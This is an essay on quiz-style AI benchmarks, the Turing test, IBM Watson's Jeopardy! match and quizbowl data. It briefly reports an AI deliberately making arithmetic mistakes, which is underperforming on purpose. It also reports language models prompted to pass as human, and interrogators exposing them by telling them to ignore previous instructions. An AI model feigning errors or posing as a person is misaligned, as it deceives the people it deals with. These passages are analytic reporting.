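# Quiz Questions as a Turing Test: Trivia Competitions, Adversarial Questions and What a High Score Shows

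## From Turing's imitation game to sets of quiz questions

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with accepted answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare computer systems with one another and with people. Since the 2010s, they have taken the questions for some benchmarks, and sometimes the rules, from trivia contests such as television quizzes and university tournaments. Trivia suits benchmarks because most trivia questions are factoid questions, which have short, checkable answers such as the name of a person, place or literary work.

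Some of these researchers describe their benchmarks as a version of the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether someone who questions it in writing can tell it from a person. Comparing a quiz to this test makes a quiz score seem much more significant. Whether that is justified depends on what Turing proposed and which parts of his proposal a quiz keeps.

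### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game for three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, asks them questions and reads typed replies, so that their voices can't identify them. At the end, the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly and may lie, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

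Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He offered that question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Success therefore depends on comparing two error rates. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and most researchers now use a simpler version in which the interrogator questions one machine and one person and has to pick out the person.

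People often quote a different figure as the pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, rightly distinguishes this prediction from the criterion for passing.

Turing chose the imitation game over a definition of thinking because he supposed that a definition would have to follow the word's ordinary use. An opinion poll would then settle whether machines can think, which he called absurd. He also liked that the game separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine doesn't need artificial skin to play, and that it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum.

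In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" into its arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal it as a machine. A wrong answer can therefore help a machine in the imitation game, though it would score nothing in a quiz.

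Turing also observed that examiners already played the game without player B, under the name *viva voce* (an oral examination), to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical one. Each question depends on the previous reply, so nobody could have written the list beforehand.

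### The "minimum bar"

Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) explicitly link Turing's test to trivia in *Quizbowl*, a paper on the school and university contest in which players may interrupt a question as someone reads it out. In the abstract, they call modern question-answering benchmarks "one variant of the Turing test". They then say, more cautiously, that a machine that equals people on a set of questions has met "a minimum bar" on the way to showing human-like intelligence.

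This is a claim about a necessary condition. A machine that cannot match people on the questions lacks something that human-like intelligence includes, but matching them is only a minimum requirement and leaves open whether the machine has such intelligence. People often make a much stronger claim alongside this one, that success at answering questions *proves* intelligence. Rodriguez and colleagues mention one form of it, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that these skills are "AI-complete", so that whoever solves question answering has solved artificial intelligence in general, but their case for quizbowl doesn't depend on it.

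Turing treated his game as a sufficient condition for thinking, whereas the minimum bar is a necessary one. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does, and such a machine would fail the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play satisfactorily. Failing the imitation game therefore shows little, while passing counts for a lot. With the minimum bar, failure is the informative result. Anyone who uses a benchmark as a minimum bar, calls it a Turing test and reads a high score as Turing would have read a pass is treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one.

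The weak claim is not quite secure either. Many intelligent people know nothing about opera and would do badly on questions about it. Whether "as well as a human" is a minimum depends on the human baseline, the score against which researchers compare a system. That score varies enormously with whom they ask. *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering*, Rodriguez's doctoral dissertation, describes benchmarks as "exams" for computers, with a reference point often based on humans. But an exam assumes a syllabus, and a person who never studied it can fail without being any less intelligent. The minimum makes most sense for a machine that has had access to the relevant facts, since its failures then point to something other than missing information.

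### What a quiz drops and what it gains

| | Turing's imitation game | Question-answering benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Free follow-up questions | Yes, on any subject | No; the questions are fixed in advance |
| Imitation of a person | Required | Irrelevant; only the answer counts |
| Human opponent | A person answers the same interrogator | Usually a stored human score, sometimes a live match |
| Fixed answer key | None | Yes |
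| Who judges | The interrogator | A scoring rule that compares answers with the key |

The most serious loss is follow-up questions. In the textbook *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, the quizbowl researcher Boyd-Graber explains why, using an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber. A language has so many possible sentences that no stored list of replies could cover a long, free conversation. On reasonable assumptions, a machine that only looked up its replies would almost never pass a test of about 300 turns. But a benchmark has a finite number of questions, so a machine could get full marks by looking up the answers in a table.

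Follow-up questions also make it possible to clarify vague answers and correct bad questions. *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, 2021) describes an imagined computer that answers "Bush" when asked who appointed Antonin Scalia to the US Supreme Court. A human examiner would ask it to be more specific, and the computer would hopefully reply "George W. Bush". That answer is wrong, because Ronald Reagan appointed Scalia in 1986. In conversation, either party can catch such a mistake, but a fixed answer key containing it would mark the right answer wrong until somebody checked the key.

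Dropping the requirement to imitate a human, however, is arguably no loss, because a quiz doesn't reward a machine for deliberately getting sums wrong or hiding what it knows.

The gains are mostly practical. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which proposes a conversational test with several people and several machines, lists the usual complaints about Turing's version: it is hard to standardize, open to adversarial strategies, and limited as a proxy for general intelligence. A quiz is easier to standardize, because every system gets the same questions and anyone can run the test again next year. Marking is also easy, because a factoid answer is a single identifiable thing. Rodriguez and colleagues could match the vast majority of their answers to Wikipedia entries, which lets a program do the scoring. But a quiz is still a limited proxy for general intelligence, and perhaps a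 worse one, since a set of factoid questions covers far less than an open conversation.

### Manchester and Cranfield

The fixed, reusable test set did not come from Turing. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber trace research on question answering to two English universities and name a "paradigm", or reason for asking questions, after each.

Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the library at Cranfield, wanted to measure how good an index was. Before Cleverdon's work, as Boyd-Graber explains in another chapter of *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, anyone who changed a search system needed a new and expensive experiment with users to find out whether the change had helped. Cleverdon's alternative, published in 1967, was to collect queries, establish once which documents were relevant to each, and then test every system on the same collection. The method assumes that what users want stays the same and that one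 relevant document is as good as another. Critics objected at the time, but Boyd-Graber thinks the assumptions mostly hold, on average.

In the Cranfield paradigm, a good system answers the questions that users want answered, and it should know more than the person asking. Google's Natural Questions dataset, for example, pairs questions that people had asked online with answers supplied afterwards.

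In the Manchester paradigm, the questioner already knows the answer and wants to learn something about the answerer. One example is the Winograd schema challenge, a set of paired questions that researchers wrote for computers. One question says that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The pair tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber chose the paradigm's name partly because Turing wrote his paper at the University of Manchester, and partly because Granada Studios, also in Manchester, created the television quiz *University Challenge*.

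Trivia belongs on the Manchester side, which affects what counts as a fair question. A search company has little use for a contorted question that no user would ever type, but an examiner may want one. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber therefore place adversarial questions, which writers craft or alter so that machines fail while people can still answer, closer to Manchester. They also point out that contests need relatively few questions to tell players apart: after 122 answers, the world accepted that IBM's Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions, whereas Cranfield-style test sets have thousands of questions and even that may be too few.

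A trivia benchmark combines Turing's purpose with Cleverdon's method, although the two men wanted rather different things. Cleverdon's method keeps people out of each new evaluation because they are slow and expensive, while Turing's test relies almost entirely on people.

### Has a machine passed the conversational test?

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the original test with large language models. They first reported results in 2025, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment. In the first two studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then judged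 which was human. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Some of the language models received a short prompt telling them to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. A win rate of 50 per cent means the interrogators did no better than chance.

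| Machine | Prompt | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four. The 15-minute replication, with 396 games, addresses the concern that five minutes is too short. ELIZA's 23 per cent means that interrogators were right 77 per cent of the time, only seven points above the figure in Turing's forecast. A program with a few hundred hand-written rules from the 1960s nearly met that forecast, so the forecast would make a lenient pass mark.

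The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge and reasoning, the staple of any quiz, in 12 per cent. Some of the most accurate verdicts came when an interrogator decided that a witness was human because the witness didn't know something an AI should know, whereas a quiz rewards knowing the answer. Jones and Bergen suggest that the conversational test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego article about the study, Bergen remarked that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower".

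The dependence on a persona looks like a weakness, because people had to tell the models how to seem human. In a Finnish experiment of May 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and had it write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected the model to fail in Finnish. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

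Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is generous with so few games, because the model would still have passed if the judges had been right 22 times and wrong 11. The Finnish result is good evidence that a model can write itself a workable role, but weaker evidence that nobody could tell the difference. Segersven and Henttonen also note that other versions of the test have produced different results.

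*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) accepts that language models now pass the test but argues that Turing's game was a thought experiment about the powers of digital computers. Founders of AI research such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition of their goal and never contemplated staging it. On this account, the fashion for staged tests goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, and to the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that started in the early 1990s. If Gonçalves is right, calling a quiz benchmark a "variant of the Turing test" gives it less authority than it appears to, since Turing's game was never a measuring instrument.

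Gonçalves argues less convincingly that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. This claim rests largely on a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into an intended form. But in the 1950 paper, Turing describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes mistakes on purpose. The condition would also seem to rule out a model that passes because someone told it to play a shy teenager, and much of the evidence that machines pass at all comes from such models.

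Boyd-Graber's textbook takes the contrary view, under the heading "No, the Turing Test has not been Solved". For Boyd-Graber, a legitimate test needs a skilled interrogator, an unrestricted subject and judges who know they are playing. Famous supposed passes each fail at least one of these requirements. Psychiatrists could not tell the program PARRY from real paranoid patients, but medical ethics kept them from pressing hard. The Loebner Prize forbade its judges to use trick questions. When Google's Duplex telephoned restaurants to book tables, the staff who answered did not know they were judging anything.

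Jones and Bergen's experiments meet two of these conditions: their interrogators could ask about anything and knew that one witness was a machine. However, the interrogators were students and online workers without special training, which fits Turing's forecast about an "average interrogator" but doesn't meet Boyd-Graber's requirement of skill. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted ordinary judges because experts tend to explain away a machine's performance. But if a pass is to count as *sufficient* evidence of intelligence, a weak judge is a serious defect, and Boyd-Graber's argument is stronger on that point.

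An interrogator's skill could matter. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. Familiarity with chatbots did not reliably help. Jones and Bergen leave trained and expert interrogators to future work, so their result shows that lay people in short chats cannot pick out a well-prompted model, but leaves open whether a practised questioner could.

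Boyd-Graber's remedy is to play the game in public, let judges learn which strategies work, and above all find better questions. Trivia writers have decades of practice at finding good questions, though they must finish writing all of them before seeing any answers.

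## Watson on Jeopardy! and what the buzzer measured

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* on the show. The contest was closer to Turing's game than most benchmarks are, because Watson competed directly against people on the same questions. But a *Jeopardy!* score also depends on betting, finding special clues and pressing a button at the right moment, so a win doesn't necessarily show that the winner knows more.

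Three contestants on the show choose from a board of 30 clues in six categories. Each clue is a statement with a dollar value, and contestants phrase their answers as questions ("What is Ritalin?"). A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score. A wrong answer subtracts it and lets the others try. Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picked the clue may answer, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that everyone must answer. Players bet after seeing its category but before seeing the clue.

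### One clue, step by step

IBM first tried an existing system called PIQUANT, which a team of four had developed over six years. It got 13 per cent of a sample of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes its replacement, DeepQA, which combines more than 100 techniques for finding answers and weighing evidence for clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

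The program first parses the clue and looks for a word that indicates the type of answer, in this case "he". It also looks for the part of the clue that the answer could replace to make a statement, such as "Nixon was presidentially pardoned". Some clues need splitting up. One asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the program had to find all four before it could compare them.

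Next, the program searches its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. IBM aimed to have the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues. Later steps can't recover a correct answer that isn't among the candidates. Looking up the answer directly in a database worked for fewer than 2 per cent of clues, because the clues involve many kinds of relation, worded in many ways.

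The program cuts the list to about 100 candidates with a quick check, such as whether each one is the right type of thing. It then searches again for each remaining candidate together with the words of the clue. For Nixon, this search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs assess such evidence. One counts the words that the sentence shares with the clue, and another looks for long stretches of similar text. Both give Ford and Nixon almost the same score because the sentence names both men. A third compares the grammar and gives Nixon a higher score, because the clue describes the man who was pardoned.

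Other scorers check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date counted against Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia ranked first on simple search scores because newspapers had often reported a border dispute. Geographical evidence helped put Argentina ahead.

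Finally, the program merges different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. A statistical model that IBM trained on questions with known answers ranks the candidates and estimates the probability that the top one is correct. The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

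### When to press

Players can stay silent on an ordinary clue, so a system needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right as well as find the answer. Ferrucci and colleagues imagine two systems that would each get 40 per cent of clues right if they answered them all. One can tell perfectly which of its answers are right, so it can attempt half the clues and get 80 per cent of those right. The other can't tell at all, so it will get 40 per cent of its attempts right however few clues it attempts.

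Watson normally tried to answer when its confidence was above about 50 per cent. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) explains why. If a clue is worth D dollars and the answer has probability c of being right, answering changes the score on average by cD − (1 − c)D, which is positive whenever c is above one half. The rule depends on calibration, the match between how confident a player is and how often that player is right.

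Former contestants who played practice games against Watson were surprised that the threshold was so low, and some objected strongly. Tesauro and colleagues calculated that it should, if anything, be lower, because a player who stays silent leaves the clue to the opponents. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a correct answer, and N the change, a negative number, from leaving the clue to the others. A wrong answer costs G and leaves the clue to the others as well. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

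cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, or c ≥ G / (2G − N).

For an average human contestant and a $1,000 clue early in the game, they estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which gives a threshold of about 44 per cent. They think 50 per cent may still have been prudent for Watson, because it was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers often revealed the right one.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold could change sharply. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its nearest rival had $13,500. A correct answer from Watson would have guaranteed the win. If Watson stayed silent or answered wrongly, the rival could stay in contention only by answering correctly. A wrong answer was no worse for Watson than silence, so the best threshold was zero.

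In simulations, Watson won 50 per cent of games with simple rules for betting, choosing clues and pressing the button, and 70 per cent with advanced strategies, even though it answered questions no better.

### The match

Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, dates the match to 14 January 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Watson played Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest players. They played two games, broadcast over three evenings in February, and the highest combined score won. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, gives the scores after each evening.

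| Player | First evening | Second evening (end of game one) | Final total | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $5,000 | $35,734 | $77,147 | $1,000,000 |
| Ken Jennings | $2,000 | $4,800 | $24,000 | $300,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $5,000 | $10,400 | $21,600 | $200,000 |

The second game was closer than the final margin suggests. Late in the game, Jennings had about $17,000 and Watson about $15,000 when Watson found the last Daily Double. In Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!*, a podcast episode presented by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Ferrucci says that Jennings could have won if he had found it instead. Before the final clue, Watson had $23,440 for the game and Jennings had $18,200. Watson bet $17,973, which would have left it one dollar ahead over the two games if it had answered wrongly and Jennings had doubled his score. Jennings bet only $1,000, and both answered correctly.

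The match was also only two games long, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in 2010 that a small number of games would not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions. They measured that with more than 2,000 clues the system had not seen before. Watson had won 39 of 55 practice games against strong former champions, or 71 per cent. Ferrucci put the chance of losing the televised match at 25 to 28 per cent, and Jennings recalls that he and Rutter each beat Watson the day before.

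### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

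In a question-and-answer session for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), Ferrucci said Watson's confidence was 14 per cent for Toronto and 11 per cent for Chicago. The system gave the category little weight because past categories had been a poor guide to the type of answer. The answers to earlier clues under "U.S. Cities", for example, had included shuffleboard and the Erie Canal. Watson also found more evidence linking Toronto to World War II, through its Lester Pearson airport. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* adds two complications from Ferrucci: there is a Toronto in Illinois, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.

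The explanation is convincing but limited. The clue never used the word "city", and when IBM reworded it to begin "This U.S. City", Watson ranked Chicago first. On an ordinary clue, Watson would not have buzzed with a confidence of 14 per cent.

Watson lost only $947 by answering Toronto. Players bet before they see the clue, so Watson's low confidence in that answer can't be the reason for the small bet, as Marcus Claims it is. According to Ferrucci, Watson bet little because it was well ahead with a whole game still to play, and had learned that a category doesn't show how hard its clue will be.

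### The buzzer

The *Jeopardy!* buzzer is a hand-held button that doesn't work until the host has finished reading the clue. A staff member then switches on a light, and the first player to press gets to answer. Anyone who presses early must wait half a second before trying again, according to Ferrucci and colleagues, or about a quarter of a second, according to Markoff. Players can therefore have an answer ready and still lose the chance to give it.

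Rodriguez and colleagues, who argue for quizbowl as a better test, object that the Jeopardy! buzzer rewards whoever has the fastest reflexes among the players who know the answer. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on, while Jennings and Rutter had to watch for the light. Scott Wolfe, a hand surgeon, estimated in The New Yorker (2011) that a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press a button. Markoff reports that Watson could press in as little as 10 milliseconds and that it beat the others to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues in one round.

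IBM had answered this charge before the broadcast. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, pointed out that Watson had to press a real button with a mechanical thumb, and that it sometimes hadn't finished computing when the light came on. More importantly, the best human players time their press to the end of the host's last word instead of waiting for the light, and this can beat Watson's fastest reaction. Watson couldn't hear the host, so it had to wait for the light.

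This shows that a person could beat Watson to the buzzer, but not that the race was even. The blogger dreeves remarked in *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!* (2011) that it would be quite a coincidence if the two advantages cancelled out exactly. IBM's own estimates suggest they didn't. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that, when both opponents were also trying to buzz, Watson would win the buzzer 80 per cent of the time against average contestants, 73 per cent against champions and 70 per cent against players of Jennings and Rutter's standard. Three equally fast players would each win a third of the time, but Jennings and Rutter would each win only about 15 per cent.

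Ferrucci gave PBS a better defence. He said that people also win at *Jeopardy!* by pressing quickly, and that Jennings himself dominated the buzzer during his winning streak. Watson therefore won by the show's normal standards. But this defence relies on the buzzer separating players who are equally able to answer, and that makes the final score a poor measure of knowledge.

Jennings has been fairly relaxed about Watson's speed. Markoff reports that Jennings and Rutter both said it was not necessarily unfair, and that Rutter added he had beaten it "a couple of times". In TheWrap's *What ‘Jeopardy’ Champ Ken Jennings Learned From Watson*, Jennings did count the buzzer among Watson's advantages, saying that he couldn't press with perfect timing whenever he knew an answer. When a radio host suggested in 2019 that *Jeopardy!* was to some degree a "crappy video game", Jennings accepted the comparison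 to a video game but called it "beautiful art".

Watson was sometimes too slow on the buzzer. In a recording from MIT OpenCourseWare, a member of Watson's side recalls the category "Actors Who Direct", in which Watson had every answer right but was slightly too slow. Jennings and Rutter needed only about a second for such short clues. The scores did not include correct answers that Watson or the champions had ready when an opponent buzzed first.

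Attempt rates and accuracy allow a comparison between Watson and the best human players that leaves out buzzer speed. Tesauro and colleagues estimated from the show's records that the ten most successful players tried to answer 85.5 per cent of clues and were right in 91.5 per cent of their attempts. In 2010, Watson was right about 85 per cent of the time when it attempted 70 per cent of clues. The comparison is rough because Watson improved before the match and the human figures come from a statistical model. Still, it suggests that Watson could beat the best players without being able to answer more questions than they could.

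dreeves proposed a fairer rule that would treat all presses within the first fraction of a second as a tie and choose among them at random. That would remove the reflex advantage but still not show which of two players knew more about the subject. Quizbowl lets players interrupt questions in an attempt to find that out.

### Watson as a product

IBM moved quickly to sell the technology. Markoff reports that it planned to announce a service for doctors, with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, on the day after the last broadcast. It later worked on cancer with Memorial Sloan Kettering and MD Anderson, two leading American cancer centres. The journalist Casey Ross says in Aventine's podcast that IBM "over-promised and under delivered" and that Watson was in essence "sold for its parts". IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, a company history, is much more positive, but its examples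 come from finance, weather forecasting and water management, not cancer.

One explanation for the disappointment is that IBM built Watson to win a contest (the Manchester paradigm) and then sold it to people who needed answers to their own questions (the Cranfield paradigm). A *Jeopardy!* player needs only a short answer and can usually stay silent when unsure. A doctor who asks about a patient may need an explanation, and there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

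DeepQA could also answer questions that weren't *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 IBM tried it on simpler questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research evaluation, and it got about 35 per cent right. After a few weeks of adaptation it got more than 60 per cent right. But IBM could retrain the system on that evaluation's own questions, which also had definite answers. Moving to medicine was a much bigger change. Less than two weeks after the final broadcast, Ferrucci told PBS that answering "how" and "why" questions might require knowledge that was much harder for a machine to learn automatically.

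## Quizbowl: questions that can be interrupted

In quizbowl, a moderator reads out a question several sentences long, and players may interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. The game descends from *College Bowl*, which the Canadian Don Reid devised after the Second World War. *College Bowl* began on American radio in 1953 and moved to television in 1959, and Granada copied it, at first without permission, to make *University Challenge*. Rodriguez and colleagues remark that quizbowl's interruptions make bad television, since viewers can't play along with a question they never hear in full. But about 10,000 middle school, 40,000 high school and 3,200 college students play quizbowl.

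Players call the interruptible questions tossups. A player who buzzes interrupts the tossup and must answer at once, without talking to teammates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that combine people and AI players, explains that each team has one chance to answer. A wrong answer costs points and shuts the whole team out of the rest of the question and out of the bonus, a follow-up question in several parts. One player who buzzes badly can therefore ruin a good team. Human teammates can shout or glare at such a player, and in the study they could mute an AI teammate.

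### The Magic Flute, clue by clue

Writers order the clues in a tossup from most obscure to easiest, which makes it a pyramidal question. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*.

The first clue is that the librettist appeared at the premiere as a character who asks for a glass of wine as a dying wish. To answer at this point, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the opera's text and also played Papageno, the comic bird-catcher. The clue doesn't name Schikaneder, Papageno or Mozart. A computer may not find all the information in one passage. In Wikipedia, the priests' granting of the wine is in one sentence and Schikaneder's role is in a picture caption, so the program has to combine the two.

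In the second clue, the same character has to ring bells to summon the woman he loves. People who have seen the opera may well recognise this even if they have never heard of Schikaneder. The third clue describes a man who claims to have killed a serpent and gets a padlock on his mouth for lying. This is Papageno again, though Rodriguez and colleagues take him for Tamino, the opera's hero. The mistake is easy to make because the first three clues are all about Papageno but don't include his name.

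The fourth clue is the first to name characters, saying that Tamino must undergo tests to rescue Pamina from Sarastro. (The printed question has "Tamina" and "Sorastro".) From here, a search for "Tamino" is enough to find the answer. The last clue, known as the giveaway, describes a Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Anyone who knows a few of Mozart's titles can work out the answer, though a computer still has to connect "enchanted woodwind" with "magic flute".

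An answer after the first sentence suggests detailed knowledge of the opera and its history, while an answer at the end requires little more than the title. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a player who answers before the others knows more. That is too strong for any single question, since the player may have read about Schikaneder the night before or may just be guessing. It is more plausible over a whole tournament, because lucky buzzes tend to even out and players lose points for reckless ones. The order of the clues also reflects what writers expect *people* to find hard, and an obscure name may be easier than a play on words for a computer with a large store of text.

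Reflexes still matter when two players recognise the same clue at the same moment, but they can't help a player who needs to hear two more sentences to know the answer. This is the main improvement on the *Jeopardy!* buzzer. The format also gets more information out of each question. Two systems often both get an ordinary question right or both get it wrong, so it doesn't show which is better. *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* argues that this happens less often in quizbowl, because each question tests several levels of knowledge.

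### The writers' rules

The format depends on writers to make every clue, including the first, point to only one answer. Players interrupt based on what they have heard so far, so if the opening fits two operas, a player can reason correctly and still name the wrong one. Players call an opening that invites wrong answers "neg bait" and complain about it in online discussions of tournaments.

Writers also save familiar facts for late in the question. A clue counts as "stock" if it has appeared in many earlier questions or is prominent in the subject's Wikipedia article. Students prepare for tournaments by studying old questions, so a stock clue in the first line would mostly reward whoever had studied the most. The giveaway should be easy for almost everybody, because top teams and novices often play on the same questions, and players blame the writer if a question "goes dead" without an answer.

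Early clues should be interesting as well as hard. One example connects the Monkees with correction fluid, because band member Michael Nesmith's mother invented it. The Academic Competition Federation, which organises tournaments, also has rules about the range of subjects. Its literature questions must cover American, British, European and world literature, with no more than one on anything written after 1990.

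Rodriguez and colleagues think these habits make quizbowl questions better test material than questions from paid online workers, which often contain accidental patterns that a program can exploit. Quizbowl writers want to entertain and teach other players, and expert editors check their drafts, so there is good reason to expect fewer ambiguous or careless questions. These habits protect less well against accidental patterns, which Rodriguez and colleagues concede their data probably contain. Writers avoid clues that players have memorised, but they have no particular reason to notice a combination of words that only a machine would pick up.

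### The QANTA data

Rodriguez and colleagues collected tournament questions going back to 1997 from two public websites. They named the collection QANTA, for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity". It contains 119,247 questions with over 650,000 sentences. Most of these sentences can in principle identify the answer by themselves, so each can serve as a separate question.

A second dataset shows how people play. On a practice website, 89,477 players saw questions appear one word at a time, and the site recorded where each player stopped the question and what they answered. Rodriguez and colleagues kept only each player's first attempt at a question and left out anyone who had played fewer than 20 questions, which reduced 5.1 million records to 3.9 million. In one record, a player typed "atlanta" at the 47th word of a question about Atalanta, a huntress in Greek myth, and the site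 accepted the misspelling. A machine would have to answer correctly before that word to beat this player.

On average, players buzzed after seeing 65 per cent of the question and were right about 60 per cent of the time. These records give a much fuller human baseline than the commonly used score of one paid worker, because 90,611 of the questions have at least five plays each. But they come from practice, where people may buzz more freely than in a tournament.

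Rodriguez and colleagues trained their systems on older material and used only championship questions from 2015 or later for the final tests. This split makes the test more realistic, because a system has to handle clues and subjects that writers introduced after its training.

### Guessing the answer

Like Watson, the system that Rodriguez and colleagues built has two main parts. The guesser proposes an answer after each new word, and the buzzer decides whether to give that answer or wait.

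The guesser chooses from about 25,000 possible answers. Rodriguez and colleagues tried five designs for it. One is a retrieval system, which joins all the training questions that have the same answer into one document. It then picks the answer whose document best matches the words of the new question, with extra weight for rare words. Another is a linear model, which learns from the training questions how strongly each word or short phrase points to each answer.

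The other three are neural networks, which turn words into lists of numbers and learn how to combine them. The simplest, a deep averaging network, starts by averaging the lists and so ignores word order. The words can still suggest the answer, since "inventor", "relativity", "special" and "general" point to Einstein in any order. A recurrent network reads the words in sequence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word in the context of the others. Rodriguez and colleagues trained these networks on single sentences, because networks trained on whole questions learned to rely on the easy clues at the end.

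The obvious measure is accuracy, which they took after the first sentence and again after the whole question. But accuracy doesn't show how a guesser would do against a person. They therefore also calculated *expected wins*, the chance of beating an average player to an average question. Let N be the number of human attempts in the records, and N_t the number in which the player had answered correctly by point t in the question. Then

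π(t) = 1 − N_t / N

is the share of attempts in which the player had *not* yet answered correctly. A machine that gives the right answer at point t would have won that share of them. Rodriguez and colleagues fitted a curve to the records, with t running from 0 at the start of the question to 1 at the end:

π(t) ≈ 1 + 0.0775t − 1.278t² + 0.588t³.

Both their paper and the dissertation print this formula without the 1 at the front. That must be a slip, because it would make an answer at the very start worth nothing, and they describe such an answer as worth the most. With the 1 restored, a correct answer is worth 0.95 a quarter of the way through, 0.79 halfway through and 0.39 at the end. The last figure also fits the players' accuracy of about 60 per cent, since roughly 40 per cent of attempts never produced a right answer.

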